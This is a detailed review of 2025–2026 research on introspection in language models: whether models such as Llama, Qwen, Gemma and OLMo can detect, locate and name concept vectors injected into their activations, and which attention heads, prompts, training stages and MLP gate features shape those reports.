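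Godet introduced this kind of test in *Introspection via localization*, a forum post of 28 December 2025. He explained concept injection to the model, showed it five numbered sentences and injected a vector over the tokens of one of them. He also wrote the start of the model's reply, which stated that it detected an injected thought located in "SENTENCE", so the model only had to supply the number. Models with around a billion parameters began to beat the 20 per cent expected from guessing, and larger ones did better still. Gemma-3-27B was right on 98 per cent of 50 predictions when he injected at layer 18 of 62. Godet had not expected this to work in small models and changed his mind about introspection. He now suspects that the hard part is getting a model to report what it has detected, a step that his prefilled reply skips.

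Given ten sentences, Llama-3.1-8B picked the right one up to 88 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent by chance. A few combinations of concept, layer and strength, including one with the vector for "origami" at layer 0, gave 50 correct answers out of 50. In a second task, the group injected the same vector into two sentences at different strengths, such as 7 and 3, and asked which was stronger. They also swapped the strengths so that a preference for one label would cancel out. Llama was right up to 83 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance.

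These settings gave the best results and are not typical. The model succeeded at both tasks mainly when the injection was in layers 0 to 5 of its 32, and localization fell to chance or below for layers 11 to 20. In the later study, Llama-8B averaged only 16.8 per cent on the ten-sentence task across all layers and strengths tested. The successful injections were also large. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues estimate in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) that the vector producing the 88 per cent result was about twice as long as a typical activation at that layer.

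Hahami and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest Llama, with one billion parameters, on examples of its own disturbed activations, and its average localization score rose from 9.6 to 60.6 per cent. They also report a gain on the strength comparison, which the model had not been trained on, but the best average there was 52.2 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance.

### Attention to the injected sentence

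To find out how information about the injection's location reaches the model's answer, the Harvard group looked at all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B. They injected a vector into one of five sentences at layer 2 and measured how each head's attention from the last token changed. They counted a head as correct if its attention increased most towards the injected sentence, which would happen 20 per cent of the time by chance.

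| Layers | Heads whose attention points to the injected sentence |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 13 per cent |
| 3 | 100 per cent |
| 4 to 8 | 67 to 97 per cent |
| 20 to 31 | 37 per cent on average |

An injection can raise or lower a head's attention to a sentence, yet all 32 heads in layer 3 attended more to the injected sentence. This looks more like a disturbance large enough to affect every head than the work of a few specialised heads. The group similarly attributes the ability to general-purpose attention, not a dedicated introspection circuit.

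The answer itself takes more layers to form. The group used the logit lens, which reads an intermediate layer as if it were the last one, to find the top-ranked sentence number at each layer. That number was right 28 per cent of the time at layer 4, 60 per cent at layer 12 and 72 per cent at layer 20. Meanwhile, the activations became more like those of an undisturbed run, and the component along the injected vector shrank roughly exponentially.

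The group uses these measurements to explain why the model doesn't report late injections. They argue that heads at every later depth still respond to the disturbance, but that turning that response into an answer takes 10 to 15 more layers. A late injection leaves too few layers, and the network dampens the disturbance before it can affect the output.

This account fits the early injections well, but its explanation of the late failures is weaker. An injection at layer 11 leaves 20 layers, more than the estimate requires, yet localization already fails there. Fading should also hurt early injections more, because they pass through more layers. The group tracked the heads only after an injection at layer 2, so the results don't show that heads in the late layers would respond to a late injection. The useful heads may be mostly in layers 3 to 8, in which case a later injection would miss them.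 The group also didn't switch off any heads to see whether the answer changed. This calls for caution, because the reader who tested Gemma 2 found that one head, in layer 34, attended more to the injected position both when the model reported an injected thought and when it wrongly said yes to a control question.

Rubin and colleagues tested separately whether information about the injection's location reaches the position where the model answers and whether the model uses it. They ran a nine-sentence version of the task on OLMo 3, a 32-billion-parameter model, and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to find the injected sentence from the activation at that position. For an injection at layer 6, the probe was right 83.1 per cent of the time and the model 37.7 per cent. For an injection of the same relative strength at layer 0, the probe was right 99.1 per cent of the time and the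 model 89.6 per cent. So a model can answer wrongly even when the information has reached the answer position, which supports the idea that part of the problem is in using it.

Information about the injection can reach later positions without any training. In networks with random weights and no question in the prompt, a probe found the injected sentence 31.5 per cent of the time just after the list and 21.5 per cent after a further 256 tokens, against 11.1 per cent by chance. When Rubin and colleagues blocked all attention from the injected sentence to later positions, the disturbance there disappeared. Attention therefore carries a trace of the injection whether or not anyone asks about it. Training adds a way to turn that trace into a number when the prompt calls for one. OLMo 3 acquired this ability during pretraining, since the 89.6 per cent score came from a base model. Lindsey's base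 models, by contrast, were very unreliable at saying yes.

### The sentence that stands out

Correctly locating the injection is evidence that information about it reached the answer. In *Introspection via localization*, Godet goes further, claiming that high accuracy must imply introspective ability. Several readers doubted this and tested it by changing the question or the sentences. When one of them asked Qwen-2.5-14B which of five sentences was the most abstract, it chose the injected one 90 per cent of the time, about as often as when asked to find the injected thought. Godet had made his vectors by contrasting specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal", so the model may simply have read the injected sentence as more abstract.

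Another reader injected nothing and put typing errors in one sentence. Qwen-2.5-14B and Gemma-3-27B then always named that sentence as the one with the injected thought. When one sentence had an injection and another had typing errors, the model chose the misspelt one 94 per cent of the time, and a warning that one sentence might be a decoy barely changed this. The models seem to pick whatever is odd in the list, and do not distinguish well between odd text and an altered activation.

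The question still determines whether the model uses the oddity. When Godet kept the injections and asked the model which sentence it preferred, its choices fell to chance. The question comes after the sentences, so if he changed nothing else, the difference must arise at later positions, in how the model reads or uses the sentences. A general push towards "yes" cannot explain this effect of the prompt.

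Such an effect is harder to establish with a yes-or-no test, because a prompt can change whether the same injection flips the answer just by shifting the initial gap between the "yes" and "no" logits. To compare prompts fairly, researchers need the logits from trials without an injection and from unrelated questions with similar initial gaps. Asking the model where the injection occurred avoids this problem, but because the "yes" is prefilled, the test can't show whether the model would have reported anything on its own.

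## Prompts that tell the model introspection is possible, December 2025 to February 2026

Asking a model where an injection occurred avoids the general shift towards "yes", but only because the experimenter writes the "yes" first. In December 2025, Theia Vogel instead kept the yes-or-no question and switched the injection off before the model read the question, so that the injection did not directly disturb the model while it answered. She used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model built for programming. In February 2026, under the name Pearson-Vogel, she and three colleagues published a larger study of the same model.

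### A shift too small to show in the answers

Vogel, in *Small Models Can Introspect, Too* (2025), gave the model Lindsey's explanation of concept injection and added the vector for "cat" while it processed that text. She then removed the vector and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. It answered that there had been none. But Vogel also measured the probability of "yes" as the next word after "The answer is", which she had written for the model. Injecting "cat" raised this probability from 0.150 per cent to 0.522 per cent, while injecting "bread" raised it only to 0.193 per cent. These differences are too small to notice by reading a few dozen replies.

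Vogel pictures the model as a collection of circuits that share the same weights. Some suppress any claim to introspect, some promote such claims regardless of whether there was an injection, and a few promote "yes" only after an injection. She looked for a prompt that would strengthen the last group. She added a document to the first message, which says that the model may have heard it can't introspect, but that this is wrong. The document explains how the residual stream and the KV cache carry information, and ends with the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With the document in the prompt, the probability of "yes" rose to 53 per cent with the "cat" injection and 20 per cent with the "bread" injection, and stayed below 1 per cent without an injection.

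The document also made the first message much longer, so for comparison Vogel replaced the document with the same number of tokens of lorem ipsum, a meaningless filler text. She got another comparison by accident, from a prompt she had used while debugging that included the document but misstated where the injection was. The model's reply in the first turn was just a pair of brackets, and according to the prompt the concept was only between them, when the vector covered the whole turn.

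| First message | "Yes" without injection | "Yes" with "cat" injected | Shift in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 0.150% | 0.522% | 1.3 |
| Explanation and document | 0.757% | 53.1% | 5.0 |
| The same, with the wrong location | 3.30% | 22.3% | 2.1 |
| Explanation and lorem ipsum | 0.020% | 4.20% | 5.4 |

The last column gives the change in the log-odds of each probability p, ln(p / (1 − p)). When "yes" and "no" together have nearly all the probability, this is the change in the gap between their logits.

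Vogel compared the final probabilities, 53% with the document and 4% with lorem ipsum, and concluded that the extra length was not the only thing that helped. That is true of the final probability but not of the injection's effect on it, because the injection moved the gap slightly further with lorem ipsum than with the document. The document did better because its starting point was already 3.6 logits closer to "yes". For this one concept, adding text of any kind seems to have increased the injection's effect, while the content of the document made the model more likely to say yes. A longer first message could help because the vector is added to all of it, which gives heads at later positions more altered keys and values to attend to.

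The effect of the prompt with the wrong location is harder to explain by readiness. This prompt raised the probability of "yes" on clean trials more than fourfold, yet it cut the effect of the injection from 5.0 logits to 2.1. The false sentence came after the document, so the document's cached keys and values were the same under both prompts. The difference must have arisen in the few tokens that followed, or in how the model read the cache when it answered. This result covers only one concept and one sentence, but it is the best sign in Vogel's post that a prompt can change how much of an injection reaches the answer without changing most of the injected states.

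### Injecting only into the cache

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues repeated the procedure with nine concepts (cats, bread, love, fear, death, truth, creativity, programming and music) and ten versions of each vector. Each trial has four steps:

1. They give the model a first user message and a ready-made reply, and add the vector at layers 21 to 42 of its 64 while it processes both.
2. They remove the vector and keep the KV cache.
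3. They add a second user message with the question, and write "The answer is" as the start of the model's reply.
4. They read off the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token.

The model generates no text at any point, so it can't rely on odd words in its own output. The signal can come only through the cached keys and values of the first turn, so attention heads must carry it. The experiment doesn't show which heads do, because Pearson-Vogel and colleagues neither measured individual heads nor switched any off.

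The prompt is slightly contradictory. It says that half of the trials contain an injection, but then says that a concept has been injected into this message and the next, which is false on clean trials. If the model's answers simply followed that second statement, it would say yes every time, but with no document it gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 per cent.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues vary how the prompt describes the intervention, and call each version a framing. The accurate framing uses Lindsey's explanation. Another wrongly says that the researcher has fine-tuned the model's weights to make a concept more prominent. A vague one says that the researcher can make a concept more salient but won't reveal how, and later asks, "Does some concept seem particularly salient to you right now?" The poetic framing doesn't mention an intervention, and asks whether anything is echoing or lingering.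 Because the question changes along with the description, a difference in results between framings can come from either one.

The study combines each framing with each of several kinds of background text. Its first version had four options, and the current one has six.

| Document | Content | What it helps to separate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only the framing | The effect of having any document |
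| Pro-introspection | Vogel's text on the KV cache, with Lindsey's abstract | |
| Lorem ipsum | Meaningless filler of the same length | Length from content |
| Poetic | Reflections on salience, attention and memory | Talk of noticing from technical information |
| Positive off-topic | Encouragement to grow vegetables on a balcony | An encouraging tone from the subject |
| Human introspection | A history of introspection in psychology, including its failures | The subject from claims about AI |

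The balcony text is a control that opens the same way as the pro-introspection document but is about growing vegetables. It tells the model that it may have heard it is unable to grow them, and that this is incorrect. The psychology text is about introspection throughout but gives the model no encouragement. It describes research in which people confidently explained choices they had never made.

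### What the 39.9 per cent compares with

The main result uses the accurate framing and averages over the nine concepts. With the pro-introspection document and an injection, the probability of "yes" is 39.9 per cent. The paper compares this with 0.3 per cent and 0.8 per cent in different passages, and both figures are correct.

| | No injection | Injection |
|---|---|---|
| No document | 0.2% | 0.3% |
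| Pro-introspection document | 0.8% | 39.9% |

When there was an injection, adding the document raised the rate of reported injections from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent. On clean trials, it raised the false positive rate from 0.2 to 0.8 per cent, an increase of 0.6 points. With the document present, adding an injection raised the rate of reported injections from 0.8 to 39.9 per cent.

In logits, the effect of the injection with the document is

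ln(0.399 / 0.601) − ln(0.008 / 0.992) ≈ −0.41 + 4.82 ≈ 4.4

and without the document it is only about 0.4. The document also moves the clean trials by about 1.4 logits. If it did nothing else, it would raise "yes" on the injected trials from 0.3 per cent to between 1 and 2 per cent. The remaining 4 logits are an interaction, in which the injection has more effect when the document is present.

Whether the document's content or just its length produces this interaction is less clear than the study suggests. *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, a March 2026 summary by vgel (Pearson-Vogel's online name), Vaněk and colleagues, gives figures for the other documents. With lorem ipsum, the injection raises "yes" from 0.8 to 4.8 per cent, a shift of 1.8 logits, which is less than half the shift with the real document. But Pearson-Vogel's earlier post gave the clean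 baseline with lorem ipsum as 0.02 per cent. The two baselines should match, because clean trials have no injected vector and the printed prompts look the same. Her other two baselines agree with the later ones. If 0.02 per cent is right, the shift with lorem ipsum is about 5.5 logits, more than with the real document.

With the poetic document, the injection lowered the probability of "yes" from 46.9 to 30.2 per cent. So a text can make the model very prone to say "yes" without making that answer more likely when an injection is present.

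The detection rate is probably somewhat too high, because vgel and colleagues chose the nine concepts from a longer list partly for how well the model detected them.

### Whether any disturbance would do

These results could also reflect the general shift towards "yes" that Godet and Sridharan found. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked 34 control questions in the same set-up. On factual questions with a clear answer, injections moved the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points under the accurate framing. But *Introspection or entropy?* points out that a sizeable logit shift barely changes a probability that starts near zero. In Vogel's version of the control, injecting "cat" raised the probability of "yes" from 0.001 to 0.005 per cent. That is a shift of very roughly 1.6 logits, given the rounding, or about a third of the shift on the introspection question.

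Even so, a general loss of confidence can't explain the result with this design. With the document, the injection removes about nine tenths of the gap between "no" and "yes". If it did the same on a factual question where "yes" starts at 0.001 per cent, "yes" would rise to about 27 per cent. A loss of confidence also can't take "yes" past 50 per cent, and in one test "yes" went much higher. Vogel tried every range of layers and chose 18 to 33, which was close to the best for "cat". With the document, "yes" then reached 89 per cent for "cat" and 73 per cent for "bread", which she had not used to choose the range, and the answers to the control questions didn't change. Injections at these layers were poor for ordinary steering, though, and no longer made the model talk about cats or bread when she asked what it was thinking about.

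Some of the "yes" shift may come from the injection changing answers the model was already unsure of, since it also affected harder questions. On questions where the model has no firm answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, the injection moved "yes" by up to 8 points. On questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, it moved "yes" by up to 25.8 points. This was larger than the shift on the introspection question in several conditions, but not with the accurate framing and the pro-introspection document.

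A further control replaces each concept vector with random noise of the same length. Averaged over 16 combinations of framing and document, noise moved "yes" by 0.24 points, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors. The size of the disturbance therefore doesn't explain the shift. The model could still be detecting anomalies, because a network may largely ignore a random direction but react to any meaningful one. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues leave that possibility open for the yes-or-no answers.

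They also withdrew one of Vogel's early claims. She had built the first turn's cache with a different model, a version of Qwen fine-tuned on insecure code, which makes it misbehave in many unrelated ways (researchers call this emergent misalignment). With the document, "yes" rose from 0.8 to 6.0 per cent, and she took this as evidence that the model had detected the swap. But in the larger study, swapping the model raised "yes" by an average of 0.8 percentage points on the introspection questions and 11.9 points on the questions with no firm answer.

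### Which concept the model can pick out

A general signal that something is abnormal could produce a "yes", but it couldn't identify the concept. Qwen rarely named the concept when asked openly, so Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave it a numbered list of the nine concepts, plus "no injection", and asked it to answer with a number. They shuffled the list five times per trial and averaged the results. The injection has stopped by this point and the answer is a digit, so a leftover tendency to say "love" can't produce the right answer by itself.

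They measured success by the mutual information between the injected concept x and the predicted concept y:

I(X; Y) = the sum over x and y of P(x, y) × log₂ [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))]

The mutual information between the prediction and the injection is zero if they are unrelated, and log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, if the prediction is always right. In the conference version, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues report that it rose from 0.62 to 1.05 bits with the pro-introspection document. They read the digits at layer 62 with the logit lens, so these values measure what can be recovered inside the model, not how well it answers.

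The model scores a third of the maximum overall, but it does very well on two of the nine concepts and much worse on the rest. At layer 62, with the accurate framing and the document, it gives 99.7 per cent of the probability to "programming" when that is the injected concept, and 95.6 per cent to "truth". But it also favours these two when another concept is injected, and together they account for three quarters of all predictions. "Love" gets 39 per cent when injected, eight times its usual share, while "cats" and "bread" each get less than half a per cent. The average over the nine concepts is about 30 per cent, against 11 per cent by chance.

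"Cat" had been Vogel's best example of detection, so a model evidently can detect an injection without being able to pick the concept from a list. The prompt also affects which concepts the model identifies. The first version of the study found 75 per cent for "death" and a total of 1.36 bits with the poetic framing and the poetic document. With the accurate framing and the pro-introspection document, the figure for "death" was 6 per cent. Vogel had suggested one reason after looking at which words the injection made more likely in the middle of the network. They included "inject" and the beginning of "Anthropic", as if the model couldn't separate the concept of a cat from the text over which she had injected it.

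Across the 16 combinations in the first version, prompts that gave a higher probability of "yes" on injected trials also tended to give more mutual information, with a correlation of 0.68. vgel and colleagues saw this as a sign that detection and identification draw on one capacity, which some prompts make more accessible than others. Results from the larger models they tested don't support that, since the correlations were 0.23 and 0.19 and neither was statistically significant. In the current version, they no longer claim to have shown that detection and identification share a mechanism.

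### The loss of signal in the final layers

In Vogel's logit lens plots for "cat", "yes" does not appear until about layer 46, although the injection ends at layer 42. The first rise, between layers 46 and 52, occurs only with a strong injection and the long prompt. A second rise, from layer 52 to about 61, occurs in every condition but is smaller without an injection. In the last two layers, "yes" falls steeply in every condition.

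Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found the same pattern across nine concepts. With the document and an injection, the probability of "yes" approaches 100 per cent between layers 58 and 62, then drops to 39.9 per cent at the output. They suggest three explanations for the drop. Post-training may have taught the model that claims to unusual abilities are unwelcome. Pretraining may have taught it this instead, because such claims are rare in ordinary text or because AI assistants in that text don't make them. Or the question may be so unfamiliar that the last layers default to a cautious "no". They didn't compare the model with its base version, which would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

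All three treat the drop as a kind of denial, and the study's other measurement makes me-too explanations of that sort incomplete.

The mutual information also peaks at layers 61 and 62 and then falls. A reluctance to say yes would lower the probability of "yes", but it should not blur the choice between nine digits, particularly as the researchers leave "no injection" out of the calculation. Some of the loss is therefore probably a general feature of the last layers. The logit lens, which Vogel warns can mislead, may add to the loss because it reads every layer with a decoder meant for the final one. For the same reason, a reading close to 100 per cent at layer 60 needn't mean that the model is nearly certain there.

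vgel and colleagues infer that the 20 per cent success rate Lindsey found in Claude may be a lower bound on what the model registers internally. It may be, but nobody in this group could look inside Claude, and the late rise in "yes" on Qwen's clean trials means that reading an earlier layer could also increase false positives. Macar and colleagues later looked for the components behind the default "no" in another model.

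### Larger models respond differently

The current version of the study repeats all the conditions on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, with three versions of each vector. It scores each condition by balanced accuracy, which averages the probability of "yes" on injected trials and the probability of "no" on clean ones, so chance is 50 per cent.

| Model, accurate framing | No document | Pro-introspection document |
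|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | about 70% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | | 88.6% |

Llama does well without help but much worse with the document. False positives rise to 97 per cent, which implies that "yes" has a probability of about 73 per cent on injected trials, lower than on clean ones. The document makes Llama more likely to answer "yes" far more than it helps the model detect injections.

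In Qwen2.5-72B the document works, but so does almost any other. With either the accurate framing or the false one about fine-tuning, most documents give more than 80 per cent, and the best combination, the false framing with the poetic text, gives 96.6 per cent. The large gain from accurate information about introspection, which made the study known, therefore appears in only one model, but Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that the signal fades in the last layers of all three.

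### Informing, permitting or redirecting attention

The model does not need a correct account of the mechanism. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scores about the same whether the prompt describes the intervention correctly or wrongly calls it fine-tuning, and the pro-introspection document raises the score by 20 to 32 points in both cases. The vague framing, which explains nothing, reaches 68 to 84 per cent with any document or none, and does best with lorem ipsum. This is evidence against the idea that the document works by literally informing the model about what it can do. The only information that seemed to matter was the location of the injection, in Vogel's accidental test.

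The document may instead work by permitting the model to say "yes". The main check on this is the clean trials, which suggest that permission explains only a small part of the effect in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B if it simply adds a constant to the "yes" logit. The list test is a second check, because permission to say yes doesn't help the model choose a digit. With the accurate framing, the pro-introspection document gives the highest mutual information of all six, ahead of the balcony text, which has a similar tone, and the psychology text, which has a similar subject. But if a default "no" normally cancels the evidence of an injection, permission could weaken that default, which would increase the injection's effect and leave clean trials almost unchanged. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that the vague framing may succeed for a similar reason, since it never prompts the model to deny having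 internal states that someone could manipulate. They also suggest that the model may simply find it easier to read what seems prominent than what someone did to its activations. Their data can't distinguish between these two explanations.

The document could instead change what heads at later positions read from the cache. The drop in Vogel's test with the wrong location and the higher mutual information both fit this. But the document sits inside the injected turn, so it adds hundreds of positions that carry the vector and can alter the states of everything after it in that turn. Lorem ipsum controls for the number of positions, but the result of that control is in doubt because the two baselines conflict. Putting the document in the second turn, next to the question, would keep the cached keys and values identical in every condition. Any remaining benefit would then have to come from how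 the model reads them or what it does with them afterwards.

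## The default denial and how training installs it, March 2026

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues saw the "yes" fade in the last layers of their models but did not look for the components that cause this. In March 2026, Macar and colleagues published a search for such components in Gemma3-27B, with Lindsey as an adviser. They found that the model answers "no" by default and that an injection can weaken this default. They also argue that the model acquires this mechanism during post-training.

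### Detection across 500 concepts

Macar and colleagues used Lindsey's prompt, his method of making vectors, and his 50 concepts plus 450 more. They injected at layer 37 of 62 with strength 4, the combination that gave the highest introspection rate, and ran 100 trials for each concept. Gemma reported an injection on 38.2 per cent of these trials and on none of the trials without one.

Gemma reported 55 concepts at least 90 per cent of the time and 63 never. It always reported garlic, and almost always chocolate and trees, but never silk, mirrors or irony. With the irony vector injected, it denied any injected thought and then compared itself to "a character in a philosophical joke", so the vector may have influenced the reply despite the denial.

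The false positive rate of zero depends on the trial number at the start of each question. Macar and colleagues used only the numbers 1 to 10 because some others produce false reports. For instance, "Trial 30" reliably leads the model to report a thought about apples when there is no injection.

They also checked whether the model detects some concepts only because their vectors point in a direction that favours "yes". They split the concepts into those the model detected at least 32 per cent of the time and the rest, and took the direction between the two groups' average vectors. If this direction alone determined detection, replacing a detected concept's component along it with an undetected concept's should make the detected concept undetectable. Detection fell from 66.1 to 39.0 per cent with this swap, but it fell almost as far, to 44.4 per cent, when they kept that component and swapped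 everything else. They also subtracted one detected concept from another and injected the difference in both directions. At most one of two opposite vectors can point towards "yes", yet the model detected both in 23.3 per cent of 1,000 pairs.

This rules out a single "yes" direction, but many kinds of disturbance could still make a network more likely to answer yes to any question. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Did I See It or Think It?*, using the same model, which can also read images. They showed it a plain grey image and injected concepts at layer 37. The model reported an injection on 44.7 per cent of these trials, and on 3 of 972 trials without one. The injections never turned a correct "no" into a "yes" on 100 unrelated factual questions. Like Lindsey's check, this one counted answers and did not measure logits.

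Their other control is harder to explain by a readiness to say yes, because it measured how often the model named the injected concept. With the same injection, the model did so 31.3 per cent of the time when asked about injected thoughts, and 3.3 per cent of the time when asked for the first word that came to mind.

### What post-training adds

The base version of Gemma reported an injection on about 40 per cent of injected trials and 42.3 per cent of clean ones. The post-trained version reported one about as often on injected trials but never on clean ones. If post-training had simply made "no" more likely on every trial, both rates would have fallen, so it must have made the answer depend on the injection.

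To find the stage responsible, Macar and colleagues tested OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers publish a checkpoint after each stage of training. The model is pretrained, then goes through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example replies. Direct preference optimization (DPO) follows, using pairs of preferred and rejected replies to the same prompt, and reinforcement learning comes last. The base and fine-tuned checkpoints had many false positives and did not distinguish injected trials from clean ones. The DPO checkpoint was the first with almost no false positives and some true detections.

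For a prompt x with preferred reply y₁ and rejected reply y₂, DPO minimises

−log σ(β [log (π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)) − log (π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x))])

where π is the probability the model gives to a reply, π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy from before this stage, σ is the logistic function and β sets the scale. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the preferred reply over the rejected one more than the frozen copy does.

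Macar and colleagues then trained the supervised checkpoint themselves on 5,000 pairs, changing one part of the training at a time. Before this training, the checkpoint scored −11.5 points on the first measure below, meaning it reported injections more often on clean trials than on injected ones.

| Further training | Detection rate minus false positive rate | Introspection rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.4 points | 7.0% |
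| A different loss that also contrasts the two replies | +14.3 points | 6.8% |
| DPO with half the preferences swapped at random | +0.6 points | 3.6% |
| Imitating the preferred replies only | −13.5 points | 4.6% |
| DPO with all preferences reversed | −21.8 points | 1.0% |

The model learns to discriminate from the contrast between better and worse replies, and the subject of the pairs hardly matters. Pairs from any one area, such as code or mathematics, produced some discrimination. Multilingual pairs alone gave +14.9 points, while safety pairs alone gave only +3.8. This is surprising if one expects the default "no" to come from training on what an AI should say about itself. Macar and colleagues did not find out why general preference training has this effect. Such training also explains only a small part of Gemma's ability, since the best result from their own DPO training of the Gemma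 base model was +4.6 points, compared with +38.2 for Google's released version.

A model can contain information about an injection much earlier in training. Rubin and colleagues found that after only 8.4 billion tokens of pretraining, a probe on OLMo 3 could locate the injected sentence 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model's own answers were still no better than guesses. Those answers became reliable later, but still before post-training. They note that locating an injection is a different task from yes-or-no detection. The two findings are compatible if pretraining teaches the model to use traces of an injection when a question presupposes one, and preference training teaches it not to answer "yes" without such evidence.

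Post-training also seems to suppress true reports. Macar and colleagues gave five post-trained models a further round of DPO on about 1,000 pairs. The preferred replies affirmed that the model has some functional counterpart of feelings or thoughts, and the rejected ones stressed that an AI is unlike a human. At strength 2, this improved the balance of detections over false positives in all five models. Training on pairs that favoured emotional language mainly added false positives, and training on pairs that favoured hedging had no effect. Weakening the refusal behaviour that models learn in post-training also raised detection and modestly increased false positives.

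In an earlier abstract, Macar and colleagues report that detection is strongest when the model answers as the assistant, which they cite as further evidence that the ability comes from post-training. But Gemma still detected some injections, without false positives, when it answered as the user or when the text had no roles. It began reporting injected thoughts that were not there when the prompt presented the exchange as a story or as a dialogue between Alice and Bob. The ability therefore does not require the assistant role, though a fictional setting can remove the restraint that makes a "yes" informative.

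### How an injection weakens the "no"

Macar and colleagues first looked for the MLP layers that affect detection. On injected trials, they replaced the output of one layer at a time with its average from clean trials. Replacing layer 45's output had the largest effect, lowering detection from 39.0 to 24.2 per cent. They also inserted each layer's output from injected trials into clean trials, and only layer 45's output clearly raised detection.

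To look inside these MLPs, they used transcoders from Gemma Scope 2, a public set of analysis tools for Gemma. A transcoder is a separate network trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input using about 262,000 features per layer, few of which are active at any time. Each feature responds to one direction in the MLP's input and adds another direction to its output. Researchers can look up which texts activate a feature most strongly, and can change one feature without changing the others.

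The gate features are the 200 that push hardest towards "no" at the last token before the reply. Macar and colleagues found them by scoring every feature:

score = (output direction · (u_yes − u_no)) × activation

where u_yes and u_no are the directions the model uses to compute the logits of the two answers. Many gate features are most active without an injection and become weaker as the injection grows, whether they add the vector or subtract it. The top-ranked one, in layer 45, responds in ordinary text to words just before an emphatic "no", as in "can't say no" or "a resounding NO".

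One feature of this kind cannot produce such a response alone, since its activity would have to fall in response to both a vector and its opposite. Macar and colleagues therefore looked for features between the injection and the gates. They found evidence carriers, which become more active as the injection gets stronger and whose output directions suppress the gates. There are hundreds of thousands of them, mostly just after the injection layer, while the gates are in layers 45 to 61. Some respond to particular subjects, such as geology when the injected concept is granite. Others respond to interjections and informal changes of topic.

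On this account, the injected vector activates many evidence carriers, each of which responds to disturbances in a particular direction. Together they suppress the gates, which weakens the push towards "no" so that the model can answer yes. Macar and colleagues tested each step by swapping feature values between injected and clean trials.

| Change | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Injected trials, with the gates returned to their clean values | Falls from 39.5% to 10.1% |
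| Clean trials, with the gates set to their injected values | Rises to at most 25.1% |
| Injected trials, with 441,000 evidence carriers returned to their clean values | Falls from 38.6% to 13.8% |
| Clean trials, with the evidence carriers set to their injected values | Rises to about 10.5% |
| Either exchange for the 200 features that most promote "yes" | Hardly changes |

The evidence for the gates is strong. Restoring at most 200 features removes most detections, and suppressing the same features on clean trials makes the model report injections that never happened. The last row suggests that an injection works by removing a "no" rather than by activating features that produce a "yes". Restoring the gates has much less effect on forced identification, which falls only from 57.7 to 46.2 per cent, so the model names the concept largely by other means.

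The account of how carriers affect gates is less complete. Restoring all the carriers for the top gate to their clean values roughly doubled its activity, which confirms that they suppress it. But the 441,000 carriers in the table are about 7 per cent of all the features in layers 38 to 61, and setting them to their injected values on clean trials produced far fewer reports than changing the gates directly. The gates probably receive the signal in other ways. For example, the injected vector stays in the residual stream, which feeds into the MLP in layer 45.

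The top gate responds much less to injections in the base model than in the post-trained model, which Macar and colleagues take as a sign that post-training builds the mechanism. But they used the post-trained model's transcoders on both models, and these transcoders may describe the base model less well.

The gates could also explain the general shift towards "yes" that Godet and Sridharan measured. A feature that responds before "no" in ordinary questions and answers may well be active when the model is about to deny that the Earth is flat. If an injection suppresses the feature there too, it weakens the "no" on both questions. Measuring the gates on unrelated questions would test this directly, but Macar and colleagues don't report such measurements.

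The circuit also doesn't show that the model recognises an injection as an injection. Its evidence carriers respond to many directions, which fits the anomaly detector Lindsey had suggested, and such a detector might also respond to odd text. Even when Singh and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B a separate option for saying that its prompt had been manipulated, it mostly chose the option saying that an activation had been altered.

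### Attention heads in this circuit

Macar and colleagues conclude that no single attention head or attention layer is critical for detection. They selected the 50 post-injection heads whose outputs seemed to most influence the gap between "yes" and "no". For each head, they trained probes to distinguish detected concepts from undetected ones, using the residual stream just before and just after the head adds its output. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.1 percentage points. They also replaced each attention layer's output with its clean average, and detection barely changed.

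These tests change or examine one component at a time, so they would miss a signal that several heads carry in parallel. The probes also compare detected concepts with undetected ones, so they would miss a head that passes on evidence of every injection equally well, even if detection depended on it. The attention weights show a similar pattern. As the injection gets stronger, the last token of the prompt attends more to the injected tokens, both for the concepts with the highest detection rates and for those with the lowest.

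The design matters even more because Macar and colleagues, like Lindsey, inject at the position where the model answers, so the model may not need attention to detect the disturbance. Their finding that single heads hardly matter in Gemma therefore doesn't carry over to designs like Pearson-Vogel and colleagues', where the information has to cross positions. Zou and colleagues later found influential heads in another task of that kind, including what they call gate heads.

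### Training a model to report injections

If the default "no" hides detections, a simple change to the model might reveal them. Macar and colleagues trained a single bias vector, which they add to the output of one MLP layer on every trial. They trained it on 400 concepts so that the model would say "Yes, I detect an injected thought" and name the word after an injection, and deny detecting one otherwise. On 100 other concepts, the best vector, in layer 29, raised detection by 74.7 percentage points and the introspection rate by 54.7 points, and the model still gave no false positives.

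The bias vector is the same on every trial, so it carries no information about whether anything was injected or what was injected. That information has to come from processing the model could already do. Under the logit lens, the vector favours "YES" in layers 33 to 36, and adding it suppresses the top gate. This looks like a lower threshold for reporting, which can raise detection a great deal without causing false positives if "yes" scores far enough below "no" on clean trials before the vector is added.

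The gain does not extend to other kinds of self-knowledge. With the bias vector, Gemma recognised only 16.1 per cent of the replies that someone else had prefilled for it, down from 36.3 per cent. Its reasoning also mentioned less often that a hint had changed its answer, and its replies were about half as long. Macar and colleagues attribute this to a more assertive style, which probably came from the short training answers.

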